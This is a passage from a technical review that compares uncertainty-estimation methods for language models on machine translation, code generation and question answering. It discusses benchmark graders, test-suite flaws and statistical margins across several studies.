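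| Eccentricity, NLI entailment | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

For Stable LM, sequence probability scores higher than the NLI-based degree matrix under COMET (0.50 vs 0.41) but lower under AlignScore (0.11 vs 0.31). Someone using only COMET to choose a method would pick sequence probability or SAR, while someone using only AlignScore would pick the degree matrix.

One possible explanation is that AlignScore and the NLI-based methods assess meaning similarly. AlignScore's training included natural language inference, so if an NLI model detects variation in a translation's meaning, that translation may also tend to get a low AlignScore.

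Three of the benchmark's methods (the degree matrix, eccentricity and the sum of eigenvalues) come in two versions, one measuring similarity between samples by word overlap and the other by NLI entailment. Two models and two datasets give 12 comparisons between the versions. Switching from word overlap to NLI raises PRR under AlignScore in all 12, by 0.14 to 0.21, but lowers it under COMET in all 12, by 0.03 to 0.09. The samples and the rest of the calculation stay the same, so the similarity measure accounts for the advantage under AlignScore.

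However, using an NLI model is not enough for a high score under AlignScore. Semantic entropy and claim-conditioned probability also use one, yet they score only 0.13 and 0.12 for Stable LM. Semantic entropy's clusters treat two translations as either matching or not, and most samples of a long sentence may end up in separate clusters. The number of semantic sets, which relies on the same kind of clusters, never has a PRR above 0.09 on translation. Both the degree matrix and AlignScore can register a partial match, so their resemblance seems to come from graded judgements of entailment rather than from NLI as such.

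The NLI-based methods' lead under AlignScore may be real, if they detect changes of meaning that COMET misses. Or it may arise because the NLI model and AlignScore make similar mistakes, for example if both are too sensitive to harmless changes of wording. Shared bias of this kind distorts results in question answering. Human ratings of the same translations could show which explanation is right, but the benchmark has none.

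Output length is a less likely cause here than in question answering, because Vashurin and colleagues found that translation quality barely changes with length.

The size of the practical benefit is also uncertain. Stable LM's German–English translations averaged 0.88 on COMET and 0.84 on AlignScore. If both scales end at 1, a perfect ordering could raise these averages by at most 0.12 and 0.16.

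### Large differences between models

Huang and colleagues found that the same method can work well for one translation model and fail for another. The table shows each score's correlation with translation quality on the French–English set, which should be strongly negative for a useful score. VRO measures how much five samples differ from the original output, comparing texts with either embeddings or BLEU. The last column uses the average of −ln *p* over tokens, which ranks outputs much as perplexity does.

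| Model | Sentences | VRO, embeddings | VRO, BLEU | Average −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 3,003 | −0.77 | −0.49 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | −0.54 | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | −0.39 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Phi-3 | 3,003 | −0.39 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3 | 100 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3 | 3,003 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 | 3,003 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

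VRO with embeddings is excellent for Gemma 2 and nearly useless for Llama 3. Chance cannot explain this gap, because with 3,003 sentences a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.04. With 100 sentences the margin is about ±0.2, so the ranking of GPT-4o mini, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is unreliable. Llama 2's result depends heavily on the prompt. Its VRO correlation was −0.75 without the model's standard opening instructions.

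The best method also changes with the model. For Llama 3, replacing the token with the lowest entropy and comparing the results with the original gave a correlation of −0.34 between uncertainty and translation quality, much better than ordinary sampling. For Gemma 2, the same method gave +0.33, so better translations tended to get higher uncertainty scores. An operator would need some graded translations from their own model before trusting either method.

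Huang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty methods are better at catching blatant mistakes than subtle ones, which might explain part of the variation between models. They use Pearson correlation, which gives extreme cases a lot of weight, so a few outputs that are not translations at all can make it strong. The correlation of −0.77 therefore doesn't prove that VRO can tell a good translation from a slightly flawed one.

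The grader may also be biased towards the embedding version of VRO, since both rely on embedding similarity. This version has a more negative correlation than the BLEU version for seven of the eight models. Embeddings may measure meaning better than BLEU does, but the score also resembles its grader, much as NLI-based methods resemble AlignScore. A second grader, such as COMET, would show how much of the advantage remains.

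### Newer test sets and low-resource languages

WMT's recent campaigns provide the human ratings that these comparisons lack. According to *Remedy* (2025), the 2024 data include 232,289 passages with ESA ratings in nine language pairs and 68,502 with MQM ratings in three. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes new test sets made from whole documents. Kocmi and colleagues chose recent texts to reduce overlap with training data, and picked harder ones using a model that predicts difficulty from the source text alone. Professional annotators rated translations in 16 language pairs, using ESA for 14 and MQM for two.

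The 2025 results also show the limits of automatic scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably below the best systems. Human reference translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs, so a metric that rewards closeness to the reference may penalise a better translation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that WMT used automatic scores to choose which systems people rated, typically 18 per pair. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate nearly all systems, using a contrastive form of ESA. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes this method, in which annotators judge several translations at once.

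Uncertainty researchers still mostly use older datasets. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) cites the reports on WMT 2014 and 2019, and the 2026 studies described earlier use datasets from 2014, 2016 and 2019. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (2025) tests translation from English into German, French and Romanian with T5, an older model family. There is some newer work at WMT itself, where the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a paper by Otmar and Bojar on recognising bad translations through perplexity and one by Servajean and colleagues on the confidence stated by models that grade translations.

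Moving to the new sets would take some work. None of the 16 pairs from 2025 has English as the target language, so methods that use an English NLI model to compare outputs would need a multilingual one. The passages are also longer, at around 100 words, which makes complete agreement between samples rarer. But WMT requires teams in its open-weights track to release their models, so researchers could compute token probabilities for the translations that people rated and test uncertainty scores against those ratings without paying for new ones.

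Low-resource languages are the largest gap, because none of the uncertainty comparisons described here covers one. The 2025 pairs do include English to Maasai and English to Bhojpuri, and WMT added Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian in 2026. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic evaluation systems correlate poorly with human judgements on low-resource languages, so if a benchmark relied on these systems, a poor result could be due to either the uncertainty method or the grader. Uncertainty methods may also perform worse on these languages, since Huang and colleagues found uncertainty less informative for models that performed a task very badly.

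## Code generation: datasets, tests and results

Running tests checks quality more directly than comparing a translation with a reference does, but test suites miss some bugs and reject some reasonable programs. Uncertainty methods designed for prose can fail badly on code.

### Tasks and test suites

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that counts the *n*-digit positive integers that start or end with 1. For *n* = 2 the answer is 18, so a test can call the function with 2 and check that it returns 18.

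MBPP problems are about as short. APPS and LiveCodeBench contain competition problems, where finding an algorithm is often the hard part. LiveCodeBench uses recent problems, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training. BigCodeBench tests practical programming with software libraries. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) counts 723 different function calls in BigCodeBench's tasks.

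| Dataset | Problems | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | Complete one Python function |
| MBPP | 500 in the test set | Write a short entry-level program |
| APPS | 1,000 introductory and 1,000 interview-level problems in one recent comparison | Solve a competition problem |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Combine functions from 139 libraries |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 in one recent comparison | Solve a problem from LeetCode, AtCoder or Codeforces |

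A program normally counts as correct only if it passes every test. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with one program, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five programs is correct.

### What the tests get wrong

Rathnasuriya and Yang show two CodeLlama solutions to the same task. One compares every pair of elements in a list, while the other compares only neighbours. If the task is to find two numbers less than 0.5 apart, both programs handle the list 1.0, 1.1, 5.0 correctly. Only the first handles 1.0, 5.0, 1.1, where the close numbers are not adjacent. Both programs would pass a test suite without such a list, and the benchmark would then penalise an uncertainty method for assigning high uncertainty to the faulty one. The EvalPlus project added more tests to catch such bugs, producing HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

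Tests can also fail a program whose logic is correct. For the problem about integers that start or end with 1, a model may write a loop that checks every *n*-digit number. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Code-MUE* that such a program ran out of time when *n* was large.

MBPP may have a more serious problem. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini solved 94% of HumanEval but only 58% of 200 MBPP problems, rising to just 65% with five attempts. In *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53% of a Java version of MBPP but 91% of the much harder problems in LiveCodeBench.

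A likely explanation is that some MBPP descriptions omit details that the tests check. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports that adding a reference solution in pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program, raised Qwen3-14B's pass rate on MBPP from 54% to 98%. The outline also reveals the algorithm, so this result doesn't prove the explanation. If the explanation is right, many "errors" on MBPP are wrong guesses about what the question meant.

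### Which datasets are nearly saturated

HumanEval is nearly saturated. At a pass rate of 94%, a model fails only about 10 of the 164 problems, which is too few to compare uncertainty methods. The pass rates above suggest that models plateau well below 100% on MBPP, although *Code Is More Than Text* calls it nearly saturated too.

LiveCodeBench is also becoming too easy for leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, failed fewer than 100 of its problems, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably fail far fewer.

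BigCodeBench looks much harder, but these studies used it to test only small models. Rathnasuriya and Yang's four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, solved between 7% and 24% of its tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang left the dataset out of their main comparison of uncertainty scores because some models produced too few correct programs. Results also depend on the set-up. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 8% in their study, while the smaller 3B version solved 30% of a 155-task subset in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026).

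### Why text similarity fails on programs

The following function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function has 27 tokens if each name, number, keyword and symbol counts as one. Renaming its three variables changes 10 tokens but doesn't affect the result. Replacing `>` with `<` changes only one token but makes the function return the smallest number. A method that measures text similarity would therefore penalise the harmless renaming much more than the serious error.

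Embeddings do not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues used CodeBERT, a model that turns code into vectors, to compare implementations of a maximum function and a minimum function. The vectors for both functions fell into one tight cluster.

CodeBLEU compares the word sequences in programs, as text-overlap measures do, but also compares their syntax trees and how data moves between variables. Huang and colleagues warn that renaming variables can still produce a large CodeBLEU distance.

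### Grouping programs by their outputs

Another approach is to run the sampled programs on the same inputs and group those that give the same results. Suppose a model writes five versions of the function above:

| Program | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Output for 5 | Output for −4, −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | −4 |
| Renamed variables | 3 | 5 | −4 |
| Sorts the list and returns the last number | 3 | 5 | −4 |
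| Uses `<` instead of `>` | 1 | 5 | −9 |
| Starts with `best = 0` | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The first three programs form one cluster and the other two each form their own, so the entropy over clusters is 0.95. The method works without the right answers because it only checks whether the programs agree.

The entropy depends on the choice of inputs. Without the list of negative numbers, the last program would be grouped with the first three, and the entropy would fall to 0.50.

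Code-MUE, proposed by Ren and colleagues, accounts for partial agreement between programs. It fills a matrix with the share of inputs on which each pair of programs agrees, divides the matrix by the number of programs, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues. In the example, this gives 0.74 instead of 0.95 because all five programs agree on at least one input.

Ren and colleagues use up to 20 inputs per problem. Half are edge cases, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model generates the other half. Two programs that crash with the same type of error count as agreeing, but two that run out of time do not. A set of slow but logically correct programs therefore gets a high uncertainty score.

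They generate 100 programs per problem, which takes most of the time. Running the programs takes less than 1%. In their sensitivity test, AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77 when they used 25 programs instead of 100, but it fell to 0.64 with five.

### Results by family of methods

Huang and colleagues tested their twelve methods on HumanEval and MBPP, counting a program as correct if it passed every test. The table shows AUROC averaged over their four open code models. VR compares five samples with each other, and VRO compares them with the original program.

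| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest −ln *p* of any token | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Average −ln *p* | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Average token entropy | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| VR, embeddings | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| VR, CodeBLEU | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| VRO, embeddings | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| VRO, CodeBLEU | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Token replacement at the largest entropy rise, VRO, CodeBLEU | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Sampling-based methods did best overall, but their lead depended on the dataset. On HumanEval, looking at the least probable token worked almost as well as sampling five more programs. On MBPP, the token-probability methods were no better than guessing, and the two averages were worse.

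Huang and colleagues conclude that CodeBLEU is a better distance measure than embeddings for code. For sampling with the open models, that is true only on MBPP, where CodeBLEU did better with all four models. On HumanEval, embeddings did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Neither measure is reliably better, which is unsurprising if both are poor measures of differences in what the programs do.

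The methods found obvious errors more easily than subtle ones. Huang and colleagues compared correct programs with programs that would not run and, separately, with programs that ran but failed at least one test. The best AUROC was on average 0.095 higher in the first comparison.

They use the same idea to explain their poor results for GPT-3.5, whose best AUROC was 0.67 on HumanEval and 0.63 on MBPP. On MBPP, 40% of GPT-3.5's faulty programs passed at least one test, compared with 27% of GPT-4o's. A program that is nearly right may vary little between samples.

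### Five failures in forty problems

However, the comparison between GPT models on HumanEval is very uncertain. Huang and colleagues write that they sampled 40 of the 164 problems, but also that they ran the closed models on all 164. The results suggest that they ran these models on only 40.

With *b* wrong programs and *g* right ones, AUROC is the number of correctly ordered wrong–right pairs divided by *bg*, with a tie counting as half a pair. Nineteen of the 20 AUROC values for GPT-4o match multiples of 1/175 after rounding, and the other falls halfway between two multiples. Since 175 = 5 × 35 and 5 + 35 = 40, GPT-4o probably failed 5 problems and solved 35. GPT-4o mini's values fit the same split.

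A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of *A* as

√([*A*(1 − *A*) + (*b* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*g* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*bg*)),

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For *A* = 0.7, *b* = 5 and *g* = 35, the three terms in square brackets are 0.21, 0.19 and 2.94. Their sum divided by 175 is 0.019, and its square root is about 0.14.

The 95% margin is therefore about ±0.27. GPT-4o's 20 results range from 0.34 to 0.72, so none is clearly different from guessing. GPT-4o mini reached 0.91 with the least probable token. This is probably a real signal, but it is the highest of 20 results based on only five failures.

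### Replacing the NLI model with a judge of code

Bouchard and colleagues found that semantic entropy fails on code because its NLI model puts nearly all programs in one cluster. Their method, functional entropy, replaces the NLI model with a language model, which is prompted to judge whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. The rest of the calculation is the same.

They tested it on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Five models from OpenAI and Google each wrote one program per problem at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether programs were equivalent. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models.

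| Method | Python (LiveCodeBench) | Java (MultiPL-E) | SQL (LiveSQLBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| CodeBLEU agreement | 0.78 | 0.67 | Not available |
| Embedding similarity | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Minimum token negentropy finds the position where the model's probabilities were spread most evenly across the possible tokens. It needs only one program and was the best of the token-probability methods in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Functional entropy and two related scores based on the same judgements had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15.

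With NLI clustering, semantic entropy performed close to chance in every language, except for an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python. But when Bouchard and colleagues averaged the NLI model's probabilities of contradiction instead of forming clusters, AUROC rose to about 0.70 on Python and between 0.67 and 0.79 on SQL.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both writer and judge, so its results partly test whether a strong judge helps simply because it can recognise a correct program. When asked directly whether its Python programs were correct, it reached an AUROC of 0.77. The share of samples it judged equivalent to the original program gave an AUROC of 0.87, so comparing programs adds information about correctness that self-assessment misses.

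The judge was right at least 93% of the time when it called programs equivalent. It more often mistook equivalent programs for different ones, with error rates of 10% to 18% on Python and possibly as high as 45% on SQL. These mistakes make the code-generating model look less certain than it is. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge lowered AUROC by up to 0.07. Five samples worked nearly as well as ten.

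Every method did worse on Java. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate makes samples look alike, but that does not explain why P(True), which uses no samples, fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Unclear descriptions or tests may be part of the cause, since the Java problems come from MBPP and faulty grades would affect all the methods.

### Uncertain tokens, plans and self-written tests

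*Code Is More Than Text* proposes three scores, each based on a different property of programs. One wrong token can break a program, so the first score averages the entropy of only the five most uncertain tokens. For the second, the model writes ten plans in plain language, and the score measures how much they differ. For the third, the model writes ten tests, and the score is the share that its program fails. These tests are separate from the official ones used to judge whether the program is correct.

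A weighted sum combines the three scores after each is converted to a rank within the dataset, so a user with a single program would need other programs to compare it with. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-14B.

| Score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | HumanEval | MBPP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement between samples, CodeBLEU | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
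| Entropy of the top five tokens | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement between plans | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Self-written tests failed | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Weighted combination | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The top-five score matched the CodeBLEU method on average and took 2.3 seconds per HumanEval problem, compared with 7.1 for CodeBLEU. Across the five models in the study, the combination averaged 0.776, while the best older method averaged 0.696.

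The paper states that the combination was best on every dataset, but its results contradict this. On the introductory APPS problems, the top-five score alone did better than the combination for Qwen3-14B, and other single scores did better for the other two models in the main table.

Much of the improvement comes from running the self-written tests. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing them lowered the combination's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62. Removing the plans or the token entropy lowered it by less than 0.01. The plans take 6.6 seconds per problem to generate, so they are hard to justify on that dataset.

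### Scores for parts of a program

Token scores can also show which parts of a program the model was uncertain about. *Code Is More Than Text* separates comments from executable code and reports an AUROC of 0.72 for the entropy of code tokens and 0.38 for that of comment tokens. Higher uncertainty in comments therefore tended to accompany correct programs. Even so, using all tokens gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.73) than using code tokens alone.

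Some systems act on such scores while the model is still writing. Rakasi and colleagues describe UnCert-CoT, which checks entropy at the start of each line and has the model reason step by step when entropy is high. AdaDec pauses at uncertain tokens and looks ahead before choosing one. Its developers reported gains of up to 15.5% on HumanEval and MBPP. When Rakasi and colleagues tried a similar approach with small models, accuracy fell in four of six tests. They suspect that an entropy threshold learned on one dataset does not suit another.

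### Weak correlations and failed corrections

Rakasi and colleagues tested three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval and found mostly weak correlations between uncertainty and correctness. For mean token entropy, the correlations were −0.42 for Llama 3.2, −0.23 for Qwen2.5-Coder and −0.22 for DeepSeek-Coder. For semantic entropy probes, which estimate disagreement from a model's internal states, they ranged from −0.20 to −0.48.

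If entropy follows a bell curve of the same width for solved and failed problems, these correlations correspond to AUROCs typical of token-probability methods in the other studies. Llama solved 85 problems and failed 79, so its correlation of −0.42 means that the group averages are 0.92 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.68 for Qwen and 0.63 for DeepSeek.

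The study's best method, with correlations of up to 0.84, samples several programs and reports the share that pass the benchmark's own tests. It is called P(True), but it differs from the self-assessment method of that name. Using this share to predict whether a program passes those same tests is nearly circular, and a user without the tests could not compute the share.

Rakasi and colleagues used BigCodeBench and HumanEval to test whether uncertainty can help a model correct itself. If a probe gave a program a high uncertainty score, the model wrote new versions until the score fell below a threshold, up to five attempts. They did not report correlations for BigCodeBench.

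On the 31 HumanEval problems, this lowered accuracy for all three models by 3 to 10 percentage points, which is only one to three problems per model. On the 155 BigCodeBench tasks, two models lost 5 and 6 tasks and the third gained 9. The evidence shows no reliable benefit but is too limited to establish harm.

Rewriting programs until they passed the tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench. Since the programs were graded on the same tests, the gain mainly shows that at least one of several attempts is more likely to succeed than the first attempt alone.

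### Confident failures and ensembles

Sampling-based methods miss repeated errors in code too. One HumanEval problem asks for the even digits between two numbers. In Ren and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-Coder consistently wrote programs that returned even integers, including 10 and 12, which are not digits. None of the programs passed, but they agreed almost completely, so the uncertainty score was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests written by the model might not help either, because a model that misreads the question may write tests with the same mistake.

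Such failures are common in small models. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled six programs for each of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and examined the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically on 31% of those problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

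They therefore combine samples from two models before computing semantic entropy. Suppose the models make different mistakes, and each repeats its mistake in all six of its samples. Each model's samples have an entropy of 0, but the 12 programs together form two equal clusters, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The drawback is that the score is just as high when one model is consistently right and the other consistently wrong.

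Combining Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and the average share of tests passed from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already reached −0.74. The ensemble of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B is better evidence that combining models helps, since its correlation of −0.71 is stronger than either member's (−0.60 and −0.67).

With a threshold that let through 5% of wrong programs, Qwen3-8B's own score accepted 40% of the right ones, and the ensemble's score accepted 72%.

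Rathnasuriya and Yang examined token probabilities and found that faulty programs often had high confidence even at their least certain tokens. They tested 17 uncertainty scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The best AUROC for each pairing of model and dataset was between 0.60 and 0.70, and no score was consistently the best.

### Why the studies disagree

Functional entropy reached an AUROC of 0.85, but AUROC did not exceed 0.70 in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study. These results seem to conflict on whether uncertainty scores work on code. The studies differ in methods, models and datasets, but comparisons within single studies can separate the effects of these differences.

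Results depend heavily on the method. Bouchard and colleagues applied NLI clustering and functional clustering to the same Python programs, and the AUROCs differed by more than 0.30 for most models. Wei and colleagues also grouped the same programs in several ways. Grouping by outputs gave the strongest correlations, ahead of CodeBLEU, embeddings, NLI and symbolic execution, which tries to prove that two programs are equivalent. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested no method that compares what programs do, which probably explains much of why even their best results were low.

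Results also vary by model, especially for methods that use token probabilities. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the entropy of the top five tokens had a mean AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3-14B, 0.67 for Devstral Small and 0.59 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on the same four datasets.

Functional entropy with GPT-4o scored 0.86 on LiveCodeBench, 0.78 on LiveSQLBench and 0.69 on the Java problems. LiveCodeBench may be an easier test of uncertainty because it mixes easy and hard problems, so a score that only tracks difficulty would do fairly well there.

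Some differences come from what each study predicts. Ren and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.85 on several datasets, but they predict whether any of 100 sampled programs passes, not whether a particular program does. Wei and colleagues correlate uncertainty with the average quality of the same programs they use to compute it. Part of this correlation is automatic, because correct programs all behave alike and a problem with many correct samples must therefore have low entropy.

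The most useful missing comparison is whether running programs or asking a language model to judge their equivalence better predicts errors on the same set of programs. Wei and colleagues tested execution without such a judge, and Bouchard and colleagues used execution only to check their judge.

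## How the choice of task changes which method looks best

Sequence probability uses the token probabilities of one output, while the NLI-based degree matrix measures how much several sampled outputs agree in meaning. Each method beats the other on two of the four question-answering datasets that Vashurin and colleagues used. The table gives PRR with up to half of the answers rejected, and also includes the version of the degree matrix that compares samples by word overlap.

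| Dataset | Stable LM 2 12B, sequence probability | Stable LM 2 12B, degree matrix (NLI) | Stable LM 2 12B, degree matrix (word overlap) | Mistral 7B, sequence probability | Mistral 7B, degree matrix (NLI) | Mistral 7B, degree matrix (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
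| GSM8K | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

With both models, the NLI version leads on CoQA and TriviaQA, but sequence probability beats it on MMLU and GSM8K. The gaps range from 0.02 to 0.17 and the reported margins of error are 0.01, so most of the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Multiple choice and arithmetic

An MMLU answer is a single letter, so sequence probability is the model's probability for that letter. Sampling can only estimate the same probabilities, and it loses detail. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all agree on it about 74% of the time. If the probability is 0.90, they will all agree about 35% of the time. Full agreement gives either answer the lowest possible uncertainty score, although the 0.90 answer is more than three times as likely to be wrong if the probabilities are accurate.

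The size of the gap on MMLU also depends on how consistently a model answers with just the letter. Sequence probability and perplexity rank outputs identically when all the outputs have the same number of tokens. Both have a PRR of 0.47 with Mistral, but with Stable LM sequence probability has 0.52 and perplexity 0.41, so Stable LM's outputs must have varied in length. Mean token entropy has a PRR of 0.45 with Mistral and 0.08 with Stable LM. Extra tokens around the letter probably account for some of this difference.

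The NLI model, not sampling itself, is the weak point of sampling methods on GSM8K. Lexical similarity, which also compares samples, scores 0.42 with Stable LM and 0.48 with Mistral, above sequence probability in both cases. Replacing the NLI model with word overlap raises the degree matrix's scores by 0.09 and 0.08 on GSM8K but lowers them on the other three datasets. An NLI model may treat two worked solutions as equivalent when they follow the same steps but reach different numbers. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid this problem.

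Asking a model to state its confidence can work better than sampling on one dataset and worse on another. Vashurin and colleagues tested six prompts for this on GPT-4o mini and on the instruction-trained versions of the two open models. With GPT-4o mini, the best prompt for each dataset beat the best sampling-based method on MMLU (0.44 to 0.32) but lost to it on CoQA (0.28 to 0.36) and TriviaQA (0.55 to 0.60). The other two models also did better with sampling on CoQA and TriviaQA. The best prompt differed between datasets. The one that scored 0.44 on MMLU, which asks for several guesses and then, in a second turn, for a confidence in each, scored only 0.19 on CoQA.

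### From answers to summaries and translations

Averaging hides these reversals within question answering but shows a larger change between kinds of task. The table gives mean PRR over the four question-answering datasets and over the six summarisation and translation results.

| Method | Questions, Stable LM | Questions, Mistral | Summaries and translations, Stable LM | Summaries and translations, Mistral |
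|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| HUQ | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Lexical similarity, ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Degree matrix, NLI | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

On question answering, six of the seven methods score within 0.04 of each other for each model, so a user loses little on average by choosing the one that needs the least computation. On summarisation and translation, the sampling-based methods score clearly higher than the others. A method that does well on one task can do badly on another. For example, HUQ had the best result of any method on GSM8K with Stable LM (0.50), but on XSum, graded by AlignScore, it scored −0.29 with Stable LM and −0.35 with Mistral.

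SAR is near the top of every column, so it is a reasonable default when the sampling is practical. This recommendation is based on two models, and the summarisation and translation results change with the grader.

### How much of the pattern is due to length

Output length, rather than task, might explain why different methods look best, since questions mostly have short answers. Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs of both models by length and computed PRR within each group, using AlignScore to grade the outputs.

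| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Claim-conditioned probability | SAR | Degree matrix, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability's score falls from 0.71 on the shortest outputs to 0.26 on the longest. The degree matrix's score rises to 0.78, then returns to 0.63, about where it started. This pattern may not be enough reason to choose sequence probability for short outputs and the degree matrix for long ones.

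The results for separate datasets don't support a simple rule based on answer length. Reference answers in CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU all average three or four tokens, but sequence probability beats the NLI degree matrix on only one of them, MMLU. GSM8K has by far the longest references, and sequence probability wins there with both models, even though it loses by 0.26 to 0.63 in the longest length band. Someone who used the length bands to choose between these two methods for arithmetic would therefore pick the worse one.

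The bands also mix datasets of very different quality. Outputs of 86 to 210 characters must be largely summaries and translations, and the degree matrix reaches 0.77 and 0.78 on them. But its PRR under AlignScore is only 0.21 to 0.31 on XSum and the two translation datasets taken separately. Most of that gap must come from differences between datasets.

Suppose a band contains 50 translations, each with a grade of 0.83, and 50 summaries, each with a grade of 0.05. These grades are close to the real averages. A score that gives every summary a higher uncertainty than every translation has a PRR of 1, even if it does not separate good translations from bad ones. The degree matrix probably benefits from this, because sampled summaries differ in meaning more than sampled translations do.

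Length still has some effect of its own, as the length-correction experiments described earlier showed. Measuring it properly would require separate length bands within each dataset. The pooled bands overstate the degree matrix's advantage on long outputs, and length cannot explain why the best method changes among short answers.

### An apparent conflict over token probabilities

Vashurin and colleagues call sequence probability a "very strong and robust baseline". Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since token-probability methods correlated most strongly with quality in only 1 of their 32 combinations of model and text dataset. On code, these methods had the highest AUROC in 3 of 14 combinations.

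Much of the conflict disappears when results are compared on similar tasks. The evidence for sequence probability comes mainly from short answers, whereas all four text datasets in the study by Huang and colleagues call for at least a sentence of output. On summaries and translations, the sampling-based methods beat sequence probability on average in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, and they usually beat the token-probability scores that Huang and colleagues tested.

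The studies also tested different scores. Huang and colleagues used the average and the maximum of −ln *p* and of token entropy, but not the probability of the whole output (sequence probability). The average of −ln *p* ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity. In the other benchmark, perplexity did worse than sequence probability on GSM8K with Mistral (0.31 against 0.47) but better with Stable LM (0.43 against 0.35). Sequence probability might therefore have performed best in some of the 32 cases, but there is no evidence that it would have done so in most of them.

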